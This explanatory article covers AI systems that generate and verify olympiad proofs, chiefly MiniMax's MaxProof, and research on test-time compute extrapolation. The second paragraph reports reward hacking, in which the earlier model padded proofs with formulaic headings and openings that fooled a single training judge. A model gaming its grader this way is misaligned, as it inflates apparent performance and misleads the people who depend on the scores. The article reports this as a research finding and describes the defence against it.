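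*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, MiniMax-M3, to generate, check, repair and rank proofs. The system scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad (USAMO), both at gold-medal level. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the same model scored 27 and 26 points when it wrote a single proof per problem, so the search added 8 and 10 points.

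MiniMax's developers first had to find a verifier that the generator couldn't easily fool. *MaxProof* reports that when a single judge supplied the training reward for the previous model, M2, scores kept rising. But the share of proofs that scored high in training and low with an independent judge also grew, from 2.9% to 8.0%. Proofs became almost three times as long, and headings such as "Step 1" and "Verification" came to appear in 70–80% of them. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.

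For M3, MiniMax built a stricter verifier with four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as extremely long proofs.
2. A model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that style can't earn points.
3. Three verifier set-ups grade it. They use two different models, with and without a marking scheme.
4. The lowest of the three grades becomes the proof's score.

Taking the lowest grade rejects some good proofs but accepts far fewer bad ones. Suppose each of the three set-ups accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, with independent errors. All three would then accept 73% of the correct proofs and only 0.8% of the wrong ones. On a problem that the generator solves in 5% of attempts, the precision ceiling rises from 19% to 83%. Real verifiers make some of the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller, but it still explains why the developers prioritized low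 false positives over average accuracy.

The verifier grades only the finished proof. The program first removes the model's reasoning chain so that the verifier doesn't have to judge false starts. MiniMax also chose one reward per proof instead of a reward for each step, to keep training stable.

M3 then learned from the verifier's records to find and repair errors itself. When M3 checks a proof, it has to list the errors before giving a verdict. In training, 70% of its reward depended on finding the right errors and 30% on the verdict, so guessing the verdict earned little. It learned to repair flawed proofs from its own successful corrections.

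At inference time, M3 itself acts as the verifier, and MaxProof treats the candidate proofs as a population in an evolutionary search. The best-graded proofs become parents for the next round. M3 either repairs particular faults in a parent or rewrites it with a new approach. Its input also includes summaries of other candidates, so it can use ideas from one proof in another. Proofs with a perfect grade stay unchanged until the end, when a tournament selects the one to submit.

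MaxProof uses compute for both separate candidates, which provide variety, and repairs, which build on what earlier attempts got wrong. Patching suits a nearly correct proof, while rewriting suits one that started badly. This matches the finding that hard problems need a mix of revision and fresh attempts.

This outer loop scored higher than a single proof, but the results don't establish that it beats a longer chain, because no single chain was given as many tokens as the whole search. The two contests have only twelve problems in total, and the 18-point gain equals fewer than three complete solutions. M3 both writes and judges the proofs, so a mistake it can't recognise may survive every round.

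*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by generating proofs in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the results, without revising them based on feedback. The paper also describes two systems that do revise their proofs. One is a check-and-repair pipeline that reached gold-medal level in 2025 with models already available to the public. The other is Aletheia, which runs Gemini Deep Think in separate generator, verifier and reviser roles and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

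### Chains that outgrow their training

The case for an outer loop depends partly on how long a single chain remains useful. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve with more test-time compute only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

Let N be the compute per task such that 99% of training compute was spent on tasks that each used less than N. This cutoff excludes rare extreme cases. A model extrapolates if it gets better at test time with, for example, 10 or 1,000 times N. Its ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. Its slope is the actual gain past N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 60% at N and 70% at 10N, but the trend predicted 80% at 10N, its slope is 0.5.

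According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and R1 probably had almost no such ability. If the longest chains in training had 100,000 tokens, a million tokens at test time would not have helped. A user with extra compute had to run several chains and choose among them by voting or with a verifier. Tillman believes that AI companies began to overcome this limit only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some subjects.

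Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. Longer chains could give better results because models extrapolate beyond the lengths they were trained on, or because they were trained on longer chains. Either way, comparisons with early reasoning models probably understate what a single chain can now do with a lot of compute.

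Extrapolation can also come from multiple agents working together. Tillman includes the number of cooperating agents among the things a system can learn to scale, and expects better coordination to raise the ceiling. Working in parallel also remains the only way to shorten the wait. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of ten million tokens takes more than two days, while 100 chains of 100,000 tokens run in parallel can finish in about 33 minutes.
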